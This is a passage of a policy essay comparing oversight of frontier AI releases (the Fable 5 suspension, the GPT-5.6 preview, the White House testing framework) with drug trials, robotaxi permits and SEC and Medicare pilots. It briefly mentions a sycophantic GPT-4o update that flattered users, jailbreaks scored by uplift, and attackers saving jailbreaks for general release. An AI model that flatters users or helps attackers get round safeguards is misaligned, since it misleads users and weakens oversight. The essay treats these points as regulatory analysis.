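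OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because of its downsides for defenders and other users. Officials supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the wider launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### What the government measured

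Neither episode was a controlled trial, and the public evidence from both is thin.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the restriction | A reported jailbreak | Possible cybersecurity risks |
| Length | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13 days with about 20 customers |
| Public test results | Anthropic's comparison with other models; success rate of the new classifier | OpenAI's own tests; no results from the preview |
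| Who decided on wider access | Commerce Department | Trump administration |
| Published standard for the decision | None | None |

Anthropic's comparison at least addressed the right question, which is how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what he can already get elsewhere. The company was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a proposed scale for scoring future jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far the jailbreak exceeds existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily he could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. If the government had adopted such a scale beforehand and set a score at which it would suspend a model, outsiders could have judged whether its action on 12 June was justified. Anthropic noted that neither developers nor governments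 had an agreed standard.

There is even less to assess for GPT-5.6. As with Alder's 20 firms, a trouble-free preview could not have ruled out a fault affecting 14% of customers, and how trusted partners use the model reveals little about how criminals would use it. The preview may have given defenders a useful head start. To find out, OpenAI or the government could have counted the flaws the partners found and fixed before 9 July and compared the total with the same teams' results using the older model.

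Nobody published an estimate of the costs either. The June directive took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to repair important software, and they had to work with weaker tools for two weeks. A government that suspends a model to improve security should count that loss as well.

### Licensing under another name

According to *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which was not among the three laws that Ball and Frazier considered. The guide calls this the act's first use against a commercial AI model. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that a particular product now needs an export licence. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export,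 which is how the licence requirement led to Americans losing access to the product.

The think tank Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the suspension contradicted the order signed ten days earlier. The contradiction is clearer in practice than in law, because the order's disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Trump had declined to create a new licence in June, but the Commerce Department kept its existing control over export licences.

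The think tank has a strong case in practice. A company that refuses a voluntary review now knows that the government can shut down its model on a Friday evening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI accepted its restrictions two weeks after the directive. Whatever its reasons, it would have been foolish to ignore what had happened to its rival.

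The episode also weakens Ball and Frazier's hope that voluntary testing would spare companies something worse. Anthropic says it let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it still lost the model three days later.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also worries about favouritism. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over a Pentagon decision to label the company a security risk. With secret rules, officials could hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's, or give one political party early access and refuse the other. The think tank does not claim that either has happened. It accepts that the suspension may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to make that power subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.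 Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, if it acts under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. On 3 August the White House said it was final, but did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether companies that followed it could still share models with foreign governments.

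By then the White House had added a second scheme, a voluntary accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. But the vice president spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

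The June order involves officials before a developer gives its first outside users access, while the accord relies on people the developer hires or appoints. An outside auditor may see far more of a company's work than a government tester with 30 days and a benchmark, but early AI audits suffered when the developer chose and paid the assessor.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices, which include independent external auditors, ways to stop an agent quickly, and a formal risk assessment before each training run, test or deployment. Work should start or resume only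 when the company's leadership is satisfied with the assessment, so the company itself decides whether to proceed.

The renamed centre was poorly equipped for a larger role. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to an AP report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics feared that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. Both could turn out to be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's findings have changed if it does not publish them.

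The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. In Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The terms Reuters reported include no requirement to publish the auditors' findings and no penalty for missing a deadline. Pre-release testing remains voluntary, although a House bill introduced in November would make NSA review compulsory.

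## What do drug trials and driverless-car permits show?

Washington's scheme for AI leaves testing before release voluntary and keeps its standards secret. By contrast, companies testing new drugs in the United States or driverless cars in California run and pay for their own trials, but they must get a public body's permission to move from one stage to the next, and anyone can read the rules.

### The phases of a drug trial

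A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the agency has 30 days to review the application, which includes the animal results and the trial plan. The White House's June order also gives government testers up to 30 days with an AI model, but the FDA can refuse permission for a trial.

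Trials then go through phases that grow in size and length:

| Phase | Usual size | Usual length | Main question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 47.3% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | 28.0% |
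| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Does it benefit patients, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | 55.0% |
| FDA review | No new patients | – | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91.8% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | What appears in ordinary use? | – |

The sizes and lengths come from the FDA. The pass rates come from Chancellor (2024). *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* analyses 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 for the data company Citeline. Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase 1, about 67 end in approval.

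Other counts differ. The FDA's guide gives undated figures of about 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) argues that phase-by-phase figures are biased. Citeline also counts a drug separately for each disease, so a drug that fails against three diseases and succeeds against a fourth has a success rate of one in four. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 synthesis, puts the failure rate in trials at roughly 80% to 91% since the 1960s. On any of these counts, most drugs promising enough to test on people never reach the market.

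Phase 3 is the most instructive phase for AI. A drug reaches it only after encouraging results in perhaps a few hundred patients, and 45% of programmes still fail. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many fail because the drug doesn't work as well as the smaller trial suggested. Alder's preview, with 30 enthusiastic firms and no comparison group, is weaker evidence than a typical Phase 2 trial.

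Drug companies have also learned to drop unpromising drugs earlier. The pass rate for Phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, which Chancellor attributes partly to companies looking for signs of benefit as well as safety at that stage. Dropping a drug then spares them an expensive trial later. An AI developer could likewise use an internal stage to find out whether a system is worth releasing.

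The FDA has traditionally wanted two large controlled trials before it approves a drug. In February 2026 two of its top officials changed that default to one controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease or from similar drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Even this looser standard requires more evidence than any AI developer has published about a release, because the trial must still include a comparison group.

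The company pays for the trials, chooses the doctors who run them and must report serious side effects to the FDA. An ethics committee has to approve each trial, and in large trials an independent board often watches the interim results. The company can stop a trial at any time, and so can the FDA, by imposing a *clinical hold*. During a hold, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, no new participants may get the drug, and patients already taking it normally have to stop unless that would endanger them. The agency sent 540 full or partial hold letters in the 2017 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), though the FDA's guide describes holds as rare.

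### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in a Phase 1 trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Two received a placebo, and six became the first people to take TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The British regulator had approved the plan, and the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had caused monkeys no apparent harm.

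The staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they took a little over an hour to reach all eight men. The first symptoms, such as severe headache, appeared 50 to 90 minutes after each infusion. By the time the danger was clear, the staff had given nearly all the infusions. All six men who received the drug suffered a violent immune reaction and multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

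Later that year, a British expert group recommended that doctors in trials of this kind dose one person and observe them before dosing anyone else. The European Medicines Agency adopted this principle in its guidelines in 2007 and strengthened it in 2017. If the staff at Northwick Park had waited two hours after giving the first man TGN1412, the drug would probably have injured one person instead of six.

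The trial was small enough, with only six people, but the staff left too little time between exposures. A harm that strikes everyone exposed shows up in the first person, so exposing the other five revealed nothing more. The gap between the first exposure and the next has to be longer than the time the harm takes to appear plus the time people need to notice it.

Alder's first stage gives the agent to 200 engineers. If they all switch it on the same morning and it deletes files, Alder will have 200 damaged projects within hours. Alder could instead let one engineer use it for a day, then five, then the rest, which would add perhaps a week. This helps only with harms that appear quickly, because Alder can't wait six months between groups to see whether security flaws come to light.

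### RotaShield

The opposite problem arose with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases in all, the difference could easily have been chance.

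The vaccine's label mentioned those cases, and health officials knew to watch for more. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending vaccination that month, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Later estimates of the added risk were around one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

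At that rate, the vaccine would have caused about one extra case in all the pre-approval trials combined. By the rule of three, researchers need about 30,000 vaccinated infants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case caused by the vaccine. They also need a comparison group, because some infants develop intussusception without the vaccine. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines, both introduced by 2006, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, half of them vaccinated. Neither trial found an increased risk. Monitoring after approval later found a small increase, which the CDC puts at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. Health authorities kept both vaccines because they prevent far more harm than they cause.

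RotaShield therefore passed a stage more than a hundred times larger than most Phase 1 trials, but that stage was still too small to show whether the vaccine caused this harm. No affordable trial would have settled every such question before approval. Health officials limited the damage by continuing to look for the suspected harm in the next stage and by having a place for doctors to send reports. OpenAI's testers had a similar suspicion about the GPT-4o update, and the company could have released it to a few more users and looked specifically for flattery.

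### The price of waiting

Withdrawing RotaShield also did harm. Rotavirus killed an estimated 440,000 children a year around 2000, nearly all of them in poor countries, where the vaccine would have saved far more children than it harmed. Those countries had no other rotavirus vaccine for years.

Delaying a safe drug also harms the patients who need it. An official who approves a dangerous drug can be called before a congressional committee, whereas patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it could have saved them. Critics of the FDA have argued for decades that this imbalance in blame makes the agency too slow.

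A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the scheme and later withdrawn lost at most about 56,000. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed some of the data. The two results are compatible because fees can pay for more reviewers, who can speed up reviews without making them worse, while a deadline alone may just produce a hasty decision. CAISI's 30 days with a model and budget of $10 million look more like a deadline alone.

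Most of a drug's wait has little to do with the FDA's decision. Clinical development took ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to an executive at the research company IQVIA in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Finding enough patients took 16.3 months on average, and companies also lost time between trials making decisions and preparing the next one. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) adds that the industry's overall success rate did not change that year, so the extra time did not come with more approvals.

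AI developers can recruit users in an afternoon and could in principle run much faster trials, but they cannot shorten the time a harm takes to appear.

### California's permits

Driverless cars endanger people who never agreed to take part in a trial, so California limits what the cars may do at each stage. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. The first allows a company to test its cars on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel, the second allows tests with nobody inside to take over, and the third allows commercial deployment.

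A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has its own pilot and deployment stages. The company may carry members of the public in the pilot stage, but may charge them only in the deployment stage. Each stage has separate permits for service with and without a safety driver. The DMV looks mainly at whether the car is safe to operate, and the CPUC mainly at the service to passengers, so a company can have approval from one agency and still be waiting for the other's.

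Both bodies can attach conditions. In June 2022 the CPUC let Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Under those conditions, a car that made a mistake would be around fewer people and slower traffic. But the results also gave little evidence of how the cars would cope with a weekday afternoon.

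### Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of times when driverless cars got in its way. Cruise, however, had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

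On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath it. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the general rule was to pull over out of traffic. The car drove about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour, dragging her. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

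Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned only from another agency that the car had moved again. Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency, and in 2024 accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

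The DMV received the complete video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it considered the cars unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver, so in effect the DMV sent it back to the first stage. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

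California's permit system failed to stop Cruise quickly after the crash. The suspension came 22 days later, and Cruise kept carrying passengers in cars with the same fault for most of that time. The DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence, much as Alder's evaluator depends on Alder's logs. But the system worked once the DMV had the evidence, because the agency could act within days, move the company back to an earlier stage without banning it outright, and give a reason anyone could understand. After the crash, Cruise's duty to hand over the full record mattered more than the mileage it had accumulated.

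### Waymo's evidence and the 2026 rules

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, went more slowly. It got California's first permit to test cars without a driver in 2018, and in late 2022 the CPUC allowed it to give passengers free rides without a driver. After the August 2023 vote, it admitted people gradually from a waiting list. It opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. By early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

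Waymo's safety record is much better documented than Cruise's was. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same cities and on the same kinds of road. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

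Waymo employees wrote the study, though a peer-reviewed journal published it. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the number of crashes, but they have to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. The study also wasn't a controlled trial, since nobody assigned trips to Waymo at random. Still, modest errors in the comparison can't explain differences as large as 85% or 90%. But 127 million miles is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths, because American drivers are involved in only about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

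An excellent average can also hide specific faults. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company updated the software and issued a recall in December 2025, but the school district reported more violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Later that month, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle dark lights, but they sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that the answers were delayed, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo could not have found that fault by testing one car at one dark light, however many times it repeated the test.

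California's new rules respond to several of these episodes. The DMV adopted them on 28 April 2026, and its announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists the main ones:

- A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary cars. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000.
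- It must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.
- It must report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as collisions and miles driven.
- Emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars operate.

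The CPUC's separate rules for robotaxis stay as they were, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The mileage requirement is a very weak test of safety. After 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the true rate could still be one every 17,000 miles, which would be terrible for a human driver. Meeting the requirement shows only that a company has some experience on the road. The DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case, and so on its staff's ability to find flaws in it. The power to restrict a fleet is more useful, because the DMV can stop a company's night-time rides in fog and leave the rest alone, which is much more targeted than the US government's directive on Fable 5.

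### Learning from the FDA's power

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, convened experts on drugs and AI to consider whether AI needs a regulator like the FDA. Its 2024 report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, explains why drug companies comply with the FDA, though it does not endorse a new agency for AI. A company cannot market a drug without the FDA's approval and will need that approval again for its next drug, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. In AI, by contrast, a rich company can often treat a fine as a routine expense.

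The FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale. It can still seek a recall, but its record after sale is worse, and much of the burden shifts to doctors, insurers and courts. The AI Now Institute concludes that the best time for a regulator to act is just before release. But California's DMV also had strong power after deployment, because Cruise needed a valid permit every day it operated. A regulator could likewise act on a hosted model at any time if the model needed a continuing licence. Open weights are more like pills already in people's bathroom cabinets, so the check before publication matters most for them.

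The institute also stresses that the FDA has to judge benefits alongside harms. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were safe. It did not require proof that they worked until 1962. AI policy has stayed closer to the 1938 law, as the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 showed.

Another benefit is that doctors and researchers understand drugs far better than they used to, because companies have to produce evidence to enter the market. The FDA analyzes the companies' data itself and sometimes disagrees with them. Since 2007 it has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. Outsiders will learn nothing similar from the secret tests in the White House's framework.

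The AI Now Institute's reservations about the FDA model are that its requirements can hold back competition, that officials move between the agency and the industry, and that the FDA has to account to the companies for its budget because their fees pay for reviews. But those fees also paid for the faster reviews in Philipson's estimate. A regulator could fund its reviews without answering to the companies by charging a general levy on the industry and giving the companies no say in how the money is spent.

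### Drugs, cars and models

An approved drug has the same active ingredient as the one tested in the trial, and a company that changes the formula has to go back to the FDA. AI developers change their models all the time, sometimes with effects as large as those of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so evidence about one version soon goes out of date. Driverless cars are an intermediate case, since Waymo updates its software too. A workable rule for AI would have to specify which changes need a new trial, perhaps any that give a system new tools or more autonomy, and let the developer make the rest while monitoring the results.

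A drug trial also tests one drug for one disease, against a measure that the company and the FDA have agreed on. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test, which makes it harder to license than a drug. For this reason, the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications much better than the models underneath them. Alder could run a respectable Phase 3 trial of whether its agent fixes bugs in hospital software faster, but it could not design one for everything customers might ask the underlying model to do.

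Car regulators have a great advantage because they can limit where a trial takes place. The DMV could confine Cruise to certain streets at certain hours, and when a Cruise car dragged a woman, there were witnesses and a wreck to inspect. Someone in San Francisco can use an AI model to attack a server in Oslo, and the victim may not find out for months. The nearest equivalents for AI are limits on users, tools and tasks, which work only as well as the developer's identity checks and filters.

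An attacker may save his best jailbreak for a model's general release, whereas diseases and wet roads can't deliberately evade a test. A safe trial record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a vaccine. To address this risk, a regulator would need paid attackers at every stage and the power to narrow access quickly when a real attacker succeeds.

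## What happened when regulators ran the experiments themselves?

Drug and car companies run their own trials, and a public body decides whether they may continue. A regulator can also run the trial itself by changing a rule for part of an industry and comparing that part with the rest. Many governments try policies in a few places first, and China does this on a very large scale. Two American agencies have gone further and used a lottery, or something close to one, to decide who gets the new rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has done this with stock-trading rules, and Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has done it with how it pays hospitals.

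### The short-selling pilot

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. From 1938 the "uptick rule" allowed short sales of exchange-listed stocks only when, roughly, the price had last moved up. Such rules, called *price tests*, were meant to stop short sellers from pushing a falling price down further. Nobody knew whether they worked. *Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation* recounts that an SEC study in 1963 suggested they did not, though the SEC acknowledged that it needed better data. In 1976 the SEC proposed suspending the tests temporarily to find out, but it did not run a large trial until 2005.

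On 2 May 2005 the SEC lifted the short-sale price tests for one third of the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 of the largest American companies. It chose them by ranking the stocks by trading volume and taking every third one, so the two groups were very similar. The SEC planned a one-year pilot but later extended it to August 2007, according to *The Uptick Rule of Short Sale Regulation*.

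The SEC had said beforehand that it wanted to learn the trial's effects on volatility, liquidity (how easily investors can trade) and how accurately prices reflect information (*Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1*, 2006). It would use the results to decide whether to remove the tests for all stocks, some or none. It also made the trading data public so that outside economists could do their own analyses.

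The effects were small. Diether, Lee and Werner (2010), in *It's SHO Time! Short-Sale Price Tests and Market Quality*, found that short selling increased in the pilot stocks. For those listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the *spread* (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) widened slightly, and prices moved a little more during the day. The effects were smaller on Nasdaq. According to a speech published by the SEC (2006), nine of the 12 outside experts at the agency's public roundtable on the evidence supported repeal, and the other three gave no direct opinion. The SEC abolished all price tests in July 2007.

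The financial crisis followed the repeal. The New England Complex Systems Institute counted 45 price falls of more than 40% in the year to October 2008, compared with at most 27 in any earlier 12-month period since July 1999. It called the repeal a major contributor to the crisis and possibly its outright cause. The count is weak evidence for that, because banks were collapsing at the same time. *Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective* describes the same difficulty with the short-selling bans of September 2008. The SEC announced them just after Lehman Brothers failed, so comparing prices before and after the bans also measures the effects of the event that prompted them.

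Unlike the critics' count, the pilot had a comparison group. But it took place in fairly calm markets, so it provided little evidence about what price tests do in a panic, when they would matter most. Traders also knew which stocks were in the pilot, so anyone planning to drive down a price had some reason to wait until the SEC stopped watching, just as an attacker might wait for an AI model's general release.

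In 2010 the SEC adopted a new restriction on short selling, which applies only after a stock has fallen 10% in a day and lasts until the end of the next day. The rule does not affect ordinary trading, where the pilot had found little need for a restriction, but it covers the conditions the pilot had missed. But the SEC introduced it for the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group this time.

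### The Tick Size Pilot

The *tick* is the smallest step by which traders may change a quoted price. In 2012 Congress, worried that too few companies were going public, told the SEC to study whether the one-cent tick was partly to blame. The argument was that wider ticks would make trading small companies' stocks more profitable for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a stock. A market maker that buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.05 earns five times as much per share as one that sells at $10.01. The extra profit might encourage market makers to trade small stocks more actively, and more small companies might then want a listing.

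In May 2015, the SEC approved a test of a larger tick, the minimum step between quoted share prices. The new rules took effect on 3 October 2016, according to NYSE's *Tick Pilot Assessment*, written with the other exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. The organisers randomly assigned 1,200 small and medium-sized companies to three groups. Traders had to quote the first group's shares in five-cent steps. For the second group, they generally had to trade in those steps too, and for the third, they also faced limits on trading away from exchanges. A control group kept the one-cent tick.

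The one clear benefit of wider ticks was that investors could buy or sell more shares at the best available price, as the Equity Markets Association, the exchanges' trade group, reported in *SEC Tick Pilot Data+Preliminary Findings*. But Citadel Securities, a large market maker with an interest in the outcome, concluded in *Market Lens* (2018) that trading had become meaningfully more expensive in all three groups. The academic researchers Bartlett and McCrary (2020) found in *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* that the extra profit shrank within microseconds of a trade, especially for market makers without the fastest computers. The SEC's own economists Pachare and Rainer (2018) showed in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices* that share prices did not move noticeably when the agency announced which companies would get the wider tick.

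*U.S. Tick Size Pilot* (2018) presents evidence that some market makers left the control stocks for the more lucrative pilot stocks, so spreads widened in the control group as well. The difference between the groups therefore understated how much the pilot raised trading costs. Under a permanent rule that gave all small stocks the wider tick, market makers would have had no reason to move between them, so even a perfect measurement of the pilot would not have shown the effect of such a rule.

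The pilot couldn't answer Congress's original question either. All its companies were already public, and a rule due to expire in two years would hardly sway a private company deciding whether to list.

Greenwich Associates' *Lessons We Can Learn from the Failure of the Tick Size Pilot* (2018) cites estimates that the pilot cost investors between $350 million and $900 million. Rewriting software probably cost the industry hundreds of millions more. That is expensive for a negative result, but at the same rate a permanent rule would have cost investors $175–450 million a year on these 1,200 stocks alone. The pilot was also easy to end. Its rules stopped applying on Friday 28 September 2018, and the old tick size returned the following Monday, according to Markets Media's *SEC to End Tick Size Pilot Sep 28* (2018).

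### The court case over regulating to learn

Many exchanges charge a fee to the trader who accepts an offer and pass most of it on as a rebate to the trader who posted it. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share for most stocks. Critics suspected that brokers were sending customers' orders wherever the rebates were highest instead of where customers would get the best deal. Defenders replied that rebates encourage traders to post better prices, which benefits everyone.

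In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot to settle the matter. It planned to put 730 randomly chosen stocks under a lower cap of 0.1 cents, ban rebates on another 730, and keep the existing rules for the rest. The experiment would end after one year unless the SEC extended it for a second.

Before adopting the experiment, the SEC asked for comments and received 150 letters. Many came from companies that didn't want their shares in a test group and asked to opt out. The SEC cut its original plan from three groups of 1,000 stocks to two groups of 730, but did not let companies opt out. The exchanges sued. They stood to lose the ability to attract orders with rebates, while off-exchange trading venues, which handled about a third of trading volume, would not face the restrictions.

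The exchanges won in June 2020, in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Judge Harry Edwards wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the SEC had no authority to impose a costly "one-off" regulation merely to find out "whether there is a problem worthy of regulation". The SEC had taken no position on whether rebates did harm and had not said which rule it might adopt after the pilot. It wanted to give the market a "shock" and see what happened, and it conceded that this might make trading worse for investors. The court held that an agency normally makes rules to correct a problem it has identified, unless its statute provides otherwise.

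Random assignment was not the main obstacle. The court explicitly left open whether the SEC may adopt experimental rules, and even the exchanges accepted that it could if an experiment met the same standards as other rules. In a separate opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the result but called it a closer case. She noted that the SEC had often run pilots on its own authority, and cited a comment letter that counted 17 still pending. In her view, the SEC only had to name the problem it was trying to solve and explain how the results would guide its next step.

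The two opinions disagree about whether the Tick Size Pilot resulted from a command by Congress. Edwards drew on the exchanges' argument that it did, whereas Pillard noted that a bill requesting such a pilot had passed only the House. Both positions have a basis, since Congress had ordered a study but not an experiment.

Four years later the SEC lowered the cap to 0.1 cents for stocks priced at a dollar or more. The exchanges sued again, arguing among other things that the SEC had been uncertain about the effects of fees in its pilot and had not explained why it was now willing to act. This time they lost, in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). The D.C. Circuit found that the SEC had the power to cap fees across the industry and had given adequate reasons.

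So the SEC could impose the lower cap on the entire market, but it could not try the same cap on 730 stocks to learn whether it was needed. The decisions are legally consistent, because in 2024 the SEC identified problems and said how the cap would address them. But they are perverse as policy, because they reward an agency for sounding certain. An AI regulator that restricted half of all agents to see what happened would risk losing in court, as the SEC did in 2020. It would be safer if it named a suspected harm, such as agents leaking passwords, and said which results would lead to which rule. Congress could remove most of the doubt by authorising such experiments in the regulator's statute.

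### Medicare's Innovation Center

Congress gave Medicare that kind of authority in 2010, when it created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation. The centre receives $10 billion every ten years to test "models", which are new ways of delivering or paying for health care. The law requires it to evaluate each one, and the health secretary may expand a model to the whole country only if it meets three conditions:

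- The secretary expects it to reduce spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending.
- Medicare's chief actuary certifies that the expansion would not increase net spending.
- The secretary determines that it would not deny or limit patients' coverage.

The second condition gives a professional who did not design the model a veto over whether it proceeds. No AI developer has described anyone with a comparable veto over its releases.

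The Congressional Budget Office (2023), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, reviewed 49 models that the centre had started in its first decade. Six produced statistically significant savings, and only four had qualified for expansion by September 2023. If none of the 49 had any effect, about one would still be expected to show significant savings by chance. The diabetes prevention programme shows why that matters. It qualified in 2016 on evidence of savings, but a later evaluation of the expanded version found none. The expanded version had also reached only 4,848 people by 2021, so it may have been a different programme in practice.

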